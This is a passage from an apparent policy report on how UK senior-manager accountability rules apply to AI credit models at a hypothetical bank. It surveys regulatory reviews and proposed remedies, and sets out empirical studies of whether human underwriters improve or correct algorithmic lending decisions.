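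According to Burges Salmon, the FCA also regards the SMCR as the right framework for responding quickly to innovation, partly because it gives firms an incentive to collect data on a technology's effects. A manager who may have to explain her decisions has a reason to ask for and keep figures on wrongful refusals.

The regulators have held this view for several years. In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked for opinions on AI and machine learning, and the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarised the answers. Respondents said that firms' existing governance and frameworks such as the SMCR were enough to deal with the risks of AI, although they thought regulators could strengthen or clarify parts of the rules on model risk.

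These responses are useful evidence of what the industry wanted, but they don't show much about whether the rules work. Many respondents would have had to pay for new rules, and they answered before generative AI was common in banks. Industry groups have since been less sure how the rules apply. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, asked regulators for clarity about AI agents but warned them not to introduce more regulation or guidance prematurely. TheCityUK, another industry group, reported in its submission *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that members wanted targeted clarity on how the SMCR and the Consumer Duty apply, particularly where unregulated technology companies are part of the supply chain.

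The FCA has offered clarification but not new rules. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, told the Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules" and would use its current standards, with a focus on fairness, transparency and accountability, according to *AI regulation in financial services*, an article by the law firm BCLP. For the same reason, *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), from the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, predicts that any enforcement over AI will come from failures to meet existing obligations, such as the duty of boards and senior managers to oversee the business.

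The Mills Review of July 2026 left this approach in place. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says that the rules for senior managers and the Consumer Duty will remain unchanged, though the law firm expects clarification on autonomous AI. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), Mills called the current framework a strong foundation but predicted that both regimes would come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin to act on behalf of firms and consumers. At Tarn, for example, the head of lending chooses the credit model's cut-off, but an AI agent that gathers evidence and negotiates loan terms could make many choices that no executive had considered.

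### The reforms that began in April 2026

The regulators were simplifying the SMCR while defending it as a framework for AI. They and the government want to halve its burden on firms without weakening individual accountability, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The PRA's first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and the FCA published parallel reforms that month.

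The most practical change extends temporary cover. Previously, someone could fill an unexpected vacancy for 12 weeks without a regulator's approval, but the bank had to apply and receive a decision within that time. The bank now has 12 weeks to submit the application, and the regulators have up to three more months to decide. If Tarn's chief risk officer resigned suddenly because of illness, an unapproved deputy could oversee the bank's models for almost six months.

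The PRA now applies the senior manager conduct rules to these temporary managers. One respondent called it unreasonable to hold a stand-in to the same standard as a permanent executive. The PRA replied that it already takes into account how long a manager has been in the role when it judges whether they took reasonable steps. The duty of responsibility still covers only approved senior managers, so the FCA could discipline Tarn's deputy for breaking a conduct rule but could not rely on the four-part test in section 66A.

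Banks can also now submit the latest version of their statements of responsibilities within a six-month window, instead of reporting each change as it happens. If Tarn moved model monitoring from the chief risk officer to the head of lending in May, the regulators might not learn of it until November. Tarn would be wise to keep its own dated record, because a breach in July could otherwise lead to an argument about which executive was in charge.

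The larger reforms need an Act of Parliament. The Treasury plans to take the Certification Regime out of legislation and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. For some senior roles, a bank would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator, without waiting for approval. These managers would have the same duties as managers the regulator had approved.

The Treasury would also repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave the subject to the regulators' rulebooks. This could reduce paperwork, but the statements are often the best evidence of who was responsible for an activity. If the regulators asked for less detail, they could find it harder to prove a case against a manager. Some respondents also warned the Treasury that having too few senior roles could leave gaps in accountability or put too much responsibility on the people who remained.

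### The FCA's paper on good and poor practice

*AI in financial services* (2026) is the FCA's main attempt to show firms how the existing rules apply. The FCA published it on 19 October, after the Treasury Committee called for practical guidance. The paper's examples come from supervision, discussions with firms and the FCA's testing programmes, in which firms can try out AI systems with the regulator's support.

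The paper covers governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, according to an account by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Firms had found it difficult to apply the general rules to new uses of AI, and the examples of good and poor practice are meant to help them.

The FCA found that firms' governance of AI lagged behind their use of it. A media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarised the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. All three appear in the bureau case at Tarn, where staff knew about the fault but no executive was clearly responsible for finding the people it had affected.

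Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, said that the FCA paper highlighted the importance of controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. Refusing a loan is such a decision. Bradley also said that firms should distinguish between uses of AI and choose controls for each, so Tarn cannot assume that the controls on its help-desk chatbot are adequate for its credit model.

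The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported for the insurance trade press in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. Tarn can buy a model from a software company, but its own senior managers remain responsible for how the bank uses it. The SMCR does not normally apply to the software company's executives. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but these expectations do not make a supplier's executives senior managers under the SMCR.

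The October paper could affect how the FCA judges a manager's conduct, even though it creates no new rules. In deciding whether a manager took reasonable steps, the FCA considers, among other things, whether they knew, or should have known, about its concerns. After October 2026, Tarn's chief risk officer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a problem with unclear accountability or weak monitoring. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet its expectations. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow. According to the article, the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

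Supporters of the existing rules can argue that these firms applied the SMCR badly, and that the FCA should enforce it before anyone adds to it. That argument is fair for a bank that never updated its statements of responsibilities. But the regime exists to make firms decide who is responsible for what, and ten years after it began, the FCA found that many had not done this clearly for AI.

Some lawyers also doubt that the paper helps managers enough. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that it does little to clarify what the regulators expect. Examples of good practice can help Tarn's chief risk officer design better checks, but she may still not know how many she could leave out before the FCA decided she had failed to take reasonable steps.

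## The view that existing rules leave senior managers exposed

Critics of the current rules think this uncertainty could leave Tarn's chief risk officer taking the blame for harm she could not have prevented. They argue that it is fair to hold a manager responsible for staff whose work she can check, but that a machine learning model may behave in ways neither she nor its developers can predict. They also doubt that threatening her with a penalty helps customers if she can't tell what needs fixing. Some of these critics represent firms that would gain from lighter liability, but MPs have also raised part of the complaint.

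### Innovate Finance's argument

Innovate Finance, a trade body for British financial technology firms, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the SMCR's requirement for managers to understand and control their risks conflicts with the use of AI models that nobody can fully explain.

Tarn's old scorecard has a dozen inputs, and the chief risk officer could see before launch how many points an applicant would lose for a missed payment. Suppose the machine learning model that replaces it has 300 inputs. A missed payment might hardly matter for most applicants but count heavily against someone who has also just moved house and is paid on irregular dates. With 300 inputs there are 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million combinations of three. Tarn's validators can test the groups they suspect the model treats badly, but they may miss a fault that affects a group nobody thought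 of.

She can ask for expert advice, but the experts may have the same difficulty. If Tarn buys the model, the supplier may refuse to reveal how it works. Addleshaw Goddard warn that detailed checks on such a tool may not be realistic.

Officials have made statements that seem to support the critics. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that no one fully understands what happens inside AI models, and that a firm's understanding has to be "almost full" where the risk is material. A model that decides 2,000 card applications a day is surely material, so a manager could conclude that Hall expects more of her than anyone can achieve. Hall said firms can partly make up for the gap by limiting and testing the model, comparing it with a simpler version and having a way to switch it off. He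 was also speaking about AI in general, and most credit models are easier to examine than a language model.

According to the argument that the duty is ineffective, a frightened manager who cannot tell which extra test would find a fault may instead pay for proof of her own diligence, such as an outside opinion that repeats the validators' report. That would help her before a tribunal but would not help the nurse.

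### The Treasury Committee's inquiry and the replies

The Committee's report of 20 January 2026 concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the "level of assurance" it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, meaning how much evidence a manager needs that a system works. The Committee did not ask the regulators to relax senior managers' duties. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar calls from lawyers for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

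Parliament published the official replies on 16 April. The Treasury said that existing rules require firms to manage the risks of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Bank of England denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach and pointed to its 2023 principles on model risk, which it planned to build on. The FCA cited a 2024 document explaining how the SMCR and the Consumer Duty apply to AI, and said the Mills Review would add to its evidence.

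The FCA maintained that senior managers must understand their firms' AI tools, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The law firm thinks the real dispute is over whether a manager needs only a general grasp of the tool and its main features or must also understand its more complex workings. It hoped that the FCA's guidance would settle this.

Rundle did not think the October paper had done so. More useful guidance for Tarn's chief risk officer might cover how many past applications to test a new model on, or how quickly to act when Ruth keeps reversing refusals for the same reason.

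The FCA seems unlikely to change the rules themselves. Sara Woodroffe, an FCA official, said in October that the regulator would not advocate legislation on AI either, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

### How well firms understand the AI they use

Critics often cite the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. In it, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, told the Treasury Committee that managers may have particular trouble seeing how models from outside suppliers work.

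The 24% of firms that claimed a deep understanding in the 2026 survey were describing only systems they had bought, so the two surveys do not show whether understanding has improved.

These figures are weak evidence about credit, because Mutton said that firms considered roughly 70% of their AI uses low-impact. A firm that only partly understands its help-desk chatbot may still understand its credit model well. A careful firm might also be more willing to admit gaps in its understanding.

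The regulators accept that some ignorance about models is normal. Mutton said they could never be sure that every institution fully understood its models. David Geale of the FCA added that his supervisors are "not coders" and would not normally examine an individual model. They look at complaints, sales trends and whether customers got the results the firm intended. This partly weakens the critics' case, because Tarn's chief risk officer can look at the same evidence without being able to explain the mathematics.

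### A careful manager and a model that fails

Addleshaw Goddard give an example of a manager who approves an AI tool in good faith. The tool had tested well, but her advisers had warned that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that no one could yet overcome. She puts safeguards in place. Customers now get a result in two days instead of a month, and for 95% of them the result is the same as before. For the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

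When deciding whether someone broke a conduct rule, the FCA considers whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. The manager in the example deliberately approved the tool, though she did not intend the harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable but says this is open to dispute.

A failure rate of 5% is very high for a lender. At Tarn it would affect 100 card applicants a day, or 25,000 over a year of 250 working days. A pilot with 1,000 similar applications should have produced about 50 failures. A manager who saw them and launched anyway would have accepted serious harm to many people, and one who did not look for them would have run a poor pilot.

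The argument works better for rare faults. If the model failed one applicant in 2,000, a pilot with 1,000 applications would have a 61% chance of containing no failures. After launch, the model would fail about one person a day. Tarn would need a pilot of about 6,000 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and someone would still have to recognise it. A manager has no obvious way to know whether the FCA would consider the smaller pilot reasonable.

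Addleshaw Goddard also argue that the SMCR was designed for human decisions and is much less clear when software makes the decisions instead. This argument is less convincing in consumer lending than elsewhere, because some lending decisions were already automated when Parliament wrote the rules. Banks had been refusing card applicants automatically for decades before the SMCR began in 2016.

Geale told the Treasury Committee that the FCA had taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term lender that did not adequately understand its algorithm and whose customers had poor results. He did not mention a penalty for a manager. He also knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management structures for AI were inadequate. The personal risk that worries managers is therefore largely untested, so it is hard to judge whether they are overestimating it.

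### When people only approve or observe

The Mills Review found that accountability stays clear in principle as AI does more of the work, because the same senior manager still answers for the activity. But evidence of meaningful control becomes harder to produce once people only approve what the AI has prepared or observe its results.

When an underwriter decides a referred application, her notes show what she read and why she disagreed with the model. If an AI agent prepares 50 loan offers a day and the senior credit officer signs them, the bank has a record of 50 signatures, which is poor evidence that he could have spotted a mistake. If the system approves credit cards without human review, the chief risk officer has only monitoring reports. They may show that defaults stayed within limits, which could have been luck.

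AI agents may respond differently to similar questions. A&O Shearman note in their account of the review that this can make it hard to reconstruct what happened and why. If Tarn reran a disputed application a year later, the agent might reach a different result, so Tarn would have to save the inputs, the model version and each step the agent took when it made the original decision.

Even so, no firm told Mills that the accountability model should change. Many were working out how to keep complying with it, and clearer guidance could give them more confidence to try new uses of AI. He recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they have taken reasonable steps as systems become more autonomous. He also saw a benefit in personal liability, because a firm racing its competitors might treat fines as a cost of growth, which is harder for executives who could be penalised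 themselves.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Two academic arguments explain why blame may be hard to place fairly. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes on the responsibility. If a machine keeps learning after its release, neither can predict what it will do, and it may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

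Most credit models are fixed once trained. Tarn's analysts, for example, test their model and then leave it unchanged until the next version, so the same application always produces the same probability of default. Matthias's argument applies better to a model that relearns every night, or to an agent that chooses its own steps. Even if the model is opaque, Tarn can find out how it scores any particular applicant, although nobody may think to check the applicant whose score would reveal a problem.

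In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. The paper examined accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

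Daniel, who confirms a refusal every minute at Tarn, is an obvious candidate for blame. The SMCR gives him some protection because it directs regulators' attention to the executives who designed his job.

An executive can end up in the same position. Suppose the chief risk officer asks for three more validators and a delay to the launch, and the chief executive refuses both. Her statement of responsibilities would still list model monitoring, so she would be the easiest person to blame. The emails recording her requests would help her defence, but a manager who never put her objections in writing would find it harder to defend herself.

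### The reply that managers choose what to deploy

Defenders of the current rules reply that Tarn does not have to use a model its managers can't explain, because the old scorecard still works. If the chief risk officer approves a more profitable but less transparent model, she exposes applicants to a risk they have no say in. She cannot predict every wrongful refusal, but she can expect some and decide whether the bank has a way to find them.

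The financial crisis partly supports this reply. Chris Coghlan, a member of the Treasury Committee, audited complex mortgage investments for a bank in 2007 and said he "didn't have a clue" what was in the models. Hall replied that some institutions had lost heavily because they did not realise how much depended on the assumption that borrowers across the United States would not all get into trouble at the same time. An executive would not have needed to understand the rest of the mathematics to ask what would happen if that assumption was wrong.

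The reply is weaker for a manager who did not make the original choice. A new chief risk officer might inherit a model that Tarn cannot switch off without suspending card sales. A supplier might also change a model after the officer approves it. Mutton told the Committee that knowing when a model has changed is one of the hardest parts of overseeing it. The officer could insist on a contract requiring notice of every change, but a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get one from a large technology company.

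A manager who keeps the scorecard out of caution can also hurt applicants. The new model might, for example, correctly approve 2,000 people a year whom the scorecard refuses. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said the regulator had seen many compelling examples of customers getting better results when lenders used AI in credit decisions, though she gave no figures.

### Whether uncertainty deters firms from using AI

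Addleshaw Goddard say the Treasury Committee appears to have received evidence that unclear standards and fear of personal liability were holding back some uses of AI. HCR Law warn of a "chilling effect" that could grow the longer firms wait for guidance.

Suppose a new credit model would earn Tarn another £600,000 a year and add £10,000 to the head of lending's bonus. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault will end her career and cost her £1.5 million. Her expected loss is £15,000, which is more than the bonus, so she keeps the scorecard. If guidance convinced her that careful testing would halve the chance, her expected loss would fall to £7,500 and she would probably go ahead.

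But the same fear would stop her from launching a model that made its extra £600,000 by treating customers badly. Geale said firms were cautious because they knew that "the buck stops with an individual", and he did not seem to regard their caution as a problem.

Adoption figures do not support a general chilling effect, since 86% of financial firms were using AI by 2026. Fear may affect what firms use AI for more than whether they use it. Very few firms gave AI agents much autonomy, but that could equally reflect doubts about the agents' reliability. The surveys can't distinguish useful projects that managers were too afraid to approve from bad ones they were right to stop.

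### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | Support | What the manager gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked guidance | Treasury Committee, Mills, some members of TheCityUK | A clearer idea of what is enough | Examples may harden into rules |
| Dedicated AI role | Raised by an MP, opposed by the FCA | An expert colleague who shares the burden | Blame may move away from whoever controls lending |
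| Safe harbour | Not among the main recommendations of the Committee or Mills | Protection if she follows a standard | Customers bear the harm the standard misses |
| Duties on suppliers | Treasury Committee, Mills, TheCityUK | Better information and more reliable services | Higher prices and new powers for regulators |

In worked guidance, the FCA would take a realistic case and explain which steps it considers reasonable. For example, it might describe a lender that reverses four refusals a week because of mistaken identity, and say that the responsible manager should order a search of other refusals within a month. A manager at Tarn could act on that immediately. But managers at a bank that could do the search in three days might treat the month as permission to wait.

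The industry disagrees about this remedy. Some members of TheCityUK want non-binding examples based on particular situations, while others fear that examples would become prescriptive rules in practice. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that many participants in industry discussions did not yet see a need for detailed guidance on AI and preferred regulators to share examples of good practice. The paper the FCA published in October is close to that, so not every firm shares the view of the lawyers who found it unhelpful.

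Committee member John Grady raised the idea of a dedicated senior manager for AI, who would have more time and expertise than a head of lending who also has to run a business. But that person might take the blame for cut-offs someone else had chosen, the position Elish warned about.

Under a safe harbour, a manager who followed an approved standard would not face a penalty even if the model later caused harm. British money laundering law has a weaker version, in which courts must consider whether a person accused of failing to report a suspicion followed Treasury-approved guidance. A standard for credit models might require independent validation, monthly checks for bias and an annual review of data sources.

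This protection would give managers more certainty than the other three remedies, but it could also give them a reason to stop looking for problems once they had met the standard. Tarn could pass all of those checks and still refuse 40 people a week because of the credit bureau's faulty matching. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by ending the protection once a manager learns of a problem, or should have learned of it. The chief risk officer would then be protected until Ruth's figures reached her, after which she would have to act.

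Duties on suppliers would address the complaint that managers cannot examine what they buy. TheCityUK wants a clear division of responsibility between financial firms and AI providers, and clearer expectations or a code of practice for companies that sell general-purpose AI and agents. The Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would let financial regulators oversee the services those providers supply. The Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow. A&O Shearman report that Mills recommended the FCA consider asking for stronger powers in this area.

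Designation would help little with a credit model. It is meant for suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and the small company that sells Tarn its scoring software would probably not qualify. A large provider could also keep its service running while a lender used it to refuse the wrong people. A duty to disclose test results, known weaknesses and changes to the model would be more useful to Tarn's managers. Suppliers would probably pass on the cost, and Tarn would still need someone who could understand the disclosures.

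## Do human reviewers make credit decisions better or fairer?

Tarn's chief risk officer could defend her controls more easily if she knew whether Maya's decisions were better than the model's. The choice between the three views of oversight also depends partly on whether underwriters make better decisions than models. If they usually do, a bank has good reason to let more applicants reach an underwriter, and if they usually do worse, it should spend the money on monitoring.

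Economists have tested human review of credit decisions at several lenders and got different results. Underwriters tended to help when they had relevant information missing from the model's data and a reason to care whether the borrower repaid. Fairness has been studied less, and the largest experiment on it used simulated lending.

### Car loans decided by people or by software

In 2013, one of the ten largest car-loan companies in the United States began randomly assigning each application to either an underwriter or software that could make the whole decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied about 2 million of these applications, which led to 140,000 loans, in *Rise of the Machines* (2021). Because the assignment was random, the two groups of applicants were alike on average.

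The company earned a 26.4% return on loans that underwriters approved and 2.7 percentage points more on the software's loans. About 21.9% of the software's borrowers defaulted, compared with about 23.5% of the underwriters', even though the software charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. In this business, a car dealer arranges the loan and sells it to whichever lender makes the best offer. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft by the same economists, describes underwriters as trying to maximise their monthly commission while competing with three to ten other lenders. An underwriter who offered low interest rates won more loans, but the company bore the losses when borrowers stopped paying.

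This was clearest around one of the company's own limits. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge more. They made unusually many loans just below 125%, often to people who had been bankrupt, and charged them less than the software did. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

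According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse than the software on risky and complex ones. This counts against tiered review, whose supporters want to send the difficult cases to people.

The experiment has several limits. The results cover only loans the company made, so we cannot tell from them how many good borrowers each side refused. Part of the extra profit came from charging customers more, which did not benefit them. The underwriters also worked from written guidelines, whereas Maya sees a model's recommendation and can add to it.

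The data ended in July 2019, before the pandemic. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that many car lenders keep human underwriters as protection against shocks missing from a model's training data. An experiment in ordinary times could easily understate that benefit.

### Suppliers who could adjust the recommendation

People did better in an experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). It covered 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose machine learning model predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

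Suppliers who had the slider deviated further from the model's recommendations. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than for the other suppliers.

Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. For public companies, and for private ones on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, the extra discretion made no measurable difference. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the extra discretion made late payment worse. The suppliers may have accepted that risk to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's, a surprisingly large effect for two months.

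These results are hard to apply directly to a bank. Trade credit is usually short-term and interest-free, and "default" here meant that a bill was up to 30 days late. Tarn would have to wait a year or two to learn as much about a card customer. The suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. One of the authors sat on the platform's advisory board.

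### Why the two experiments disagree

The two findings are compatible. The car lender replaced its underwriters with software, while the suppliers kept the software and added their own judgement. People can do worse than a model overall and still improve its results in a few cases.

The suppliers also had better information than the car underwriters. They see a customer's orders change from month to month and may visit its premises. A note in one supplier's file recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start, a detail no credit bureau would have. The car underwriters worked mostly from applications and credit records, which software handles well. Dealers sometimes told them more, but a dealer wants the sale to go through and has little reason to pass on bad news.

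A supplier that gives credit unwisely loses its own money, while the car underwriters could earn commission on loans that later failed. The suppliers' results also got worse when they had to compete for customers, which suggests that pressure to win business can worsen even well-informed people's judgement.

Access to information probably also explains the conflicting results on difficult cases. Jansen and colleagues counted a loan as complex if a statistical forecast of default was likely to be far off. Costello and colleagues found the largest gains among companies that published little about themselves. Both kinds of borrower are hard for a model to assess, but only the suppliers could easily find out more about the borrower.

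Maya sees every applicant in Tarn's referral band, whether or not she can learn anything new about them. The nurse who missed payments while on unpaid leave can tell Maya about the leave, but another applicant with the same PD may simply have high balances and a short credit history.

Suppose Maya reviews 100 card applicants with a PD of 10%, whom Tarn would otherwise refuse automatically. Ninety would repay, earning Tarn £315 each, and ten would default, costing it £3,600 each. If she approved 50 of them at random, five would default and Tarn would lose £3,825. To improve on automatic refusal, her questions would have to reduce the number of defaulters among those 50 to three. Tarn would then gain £4,005, just enough to cover the 100 reviews at £40 each.

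### Loan officers who can overrule an AI

At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the credit decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought people back into the process, partly because a legal cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. An officer now reads the AI's recommendation, interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

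*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined about 18,500 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The officers set larger amounts, longer terms and lower interest rates than the AI recommended.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
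| Profit | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

In the paper's introduction, the officers' average contribution to profit is positive, but in its detailed results it is a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers improved on the AI's terms for 52% of the loans, but a few very bad results outweighed those gains.

The comparison is uncertain because nobody knows how borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans, and the calculation appears to use the amount and rate it suggested for those loans anyway. The study also leaves out all applicants the officers refused.

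The study is more useful for understanding when officers helped. Officers contributed more to profit when their notes recorded facts that the AI did not use, such as a son's willingness to help with the payments or an explanation for a lawsuit. They contributed less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. These are correlations, but they fit the results of the two experiments well.

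In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on how their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Afterwards, personal ties and targets harmed decisions less, and the extra information became more valuable. But the effects of tiredness and distrust of the AI got worse, possibly because officers now had more to worry about.

Other studies suggest that a few well-chosen overrides work better than many. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment to test how loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was usually sensible and that frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a few cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. When evaluators could see those reasons, they refused fewer good borrowers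 without approving significantly more bad ones, though Lu gave no figures.

Human review can make a credit decision more accurate but less favourable to the applicant. The American online lender LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that those who had a human review paid higher interest. The increases predicted later defaults better than the algorithm's estimate alone, so the reviewers seem to have spotted real risk. If Tarn's underwriters worked the same way, some applicants who asked for a human review would get a worse offer as a result.

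### Whether reviewers correct a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on fairness, with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, examines whether these professionals would correct a system that discriminated by gender and nationality.

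The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending part, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300 points. The applicant could return any amount to the lender, including nothing. The researchers trained two models on these results, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and a "fair" one that left both out. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

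Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, with advice from the generic model, the fair model or neither. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicants had behaved. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The warning had little visible effect, which casts doubt on whether the EU AI Act's requirement that systems help overseers remain aware of automation bias will work. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing any applicants, most of the German professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and most of the Italians had said they preferred Italian ones. They could use the model's advice without giving up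 that preference.

In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants discussed their choices. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. An instruction to "watch for bias" would therefore probably achieve less at Tarn than a list of specific signs of bias and a promise that the bank would accept the cost of overrides.

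The experiment was only partly like lending. People were assessed on whether they would choose to send money back, not on whether they could afford a loan. The professionals had to pick one person from each pair and could not ask questions, so they could not use the kind of information that helped the suppliers. The results are good evidence that reviewers with no new facts do not remove a model's bias, but weaker evidence about an underwriter who interviews applicants.

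Some evidence from real loans is encouraging. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company and found less gender bias when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations of the machine's output. These evaluators also reduced defaults compared with the machine alone, but neither the information nor the explanations were enough on their own.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), by Talia Gillis, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, explains why a fair model may not lead to fair decisions. In the paper's mathematical model, a person combines a machine's prediction with their own beliefs. If the machine ignores a characteristic such as sex, a biased person may adjust the prediction to account for it. Removing sex from the machine's inputs can then leave the gap between men and women unchanged, or widen it.

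Suppose that men and women with the same credit file default equally often, and that Tarn's model, which ignores sex, gives a woman a PD of 5%. An underwriter who wrongly believes that women are riskier adds one percentage point, raising her PD to 6%. Tarn's system starts to recommend refusal at 5.5%, so he turns her down. If the model had taken sex into account and still produced 5%, he would have had less reason to change it.

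Gillis and her colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which predictions that used gender reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. Neither result is a general rule. The theory depends on assumptions about the data and the decision-maker, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, leaving gender out of the model did reduce gender bias. US law prevents lenders from using sex in a credit model. Tarn could still test its model's accuracy separately for men and women and show its underwriters the results, which might correct the false belief.

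### How often people follow the machine

The lending studies give limited support to the argument, often made by people who prefer system-level oversight, that reviewers just accept what the machine recommends. The Chinese loan officers approved thousands of applications that the AI would have refused, and the suppliers in the slider experiment departed from the recommended limits by an average of 62%.

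The Joint Research Centre's findings can be read in different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team that published summaries of the project, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements can be true if the advice from each system had only a modest effect. Reviewers who don't blindly trust a biased model may still fail to correct it because they share its bias.

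Research in other fields is mixed too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment in college admissions, found that arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions made little difference to experts' decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not help radiologists on average, but extra information about the patient did. Doctors and admissions staff have different training and incentives from underwriters, but the radiology result matches the lending studies closely.

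None of these studies tested a job like Daniel's. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant, and the suppliers knew many of their customers. Daniel has one minute for each case, so he would probably follow the machine far more often than they did.

The lending studies also tested models that produce scores or loan terms, not language models that read documents and write advice. A language model that reads an underwriter's notes, or asks the nurse why she missed two payments, could remove more of underwriters' advantage. The suppliers' judgement added nothing for private companies on social media, perhaps because Credit2B's model could already use similar information. Until lenders test language models on real applications, the older results are an uncertain guide to how much underwriters can still add.

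### What gives a reviewer real influence

Experiments can measure whether human reviewers help, but they show less about daily work in a bank. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, staff of the credit bureau SCHUFA and officials from BaFin, the financial regulator.

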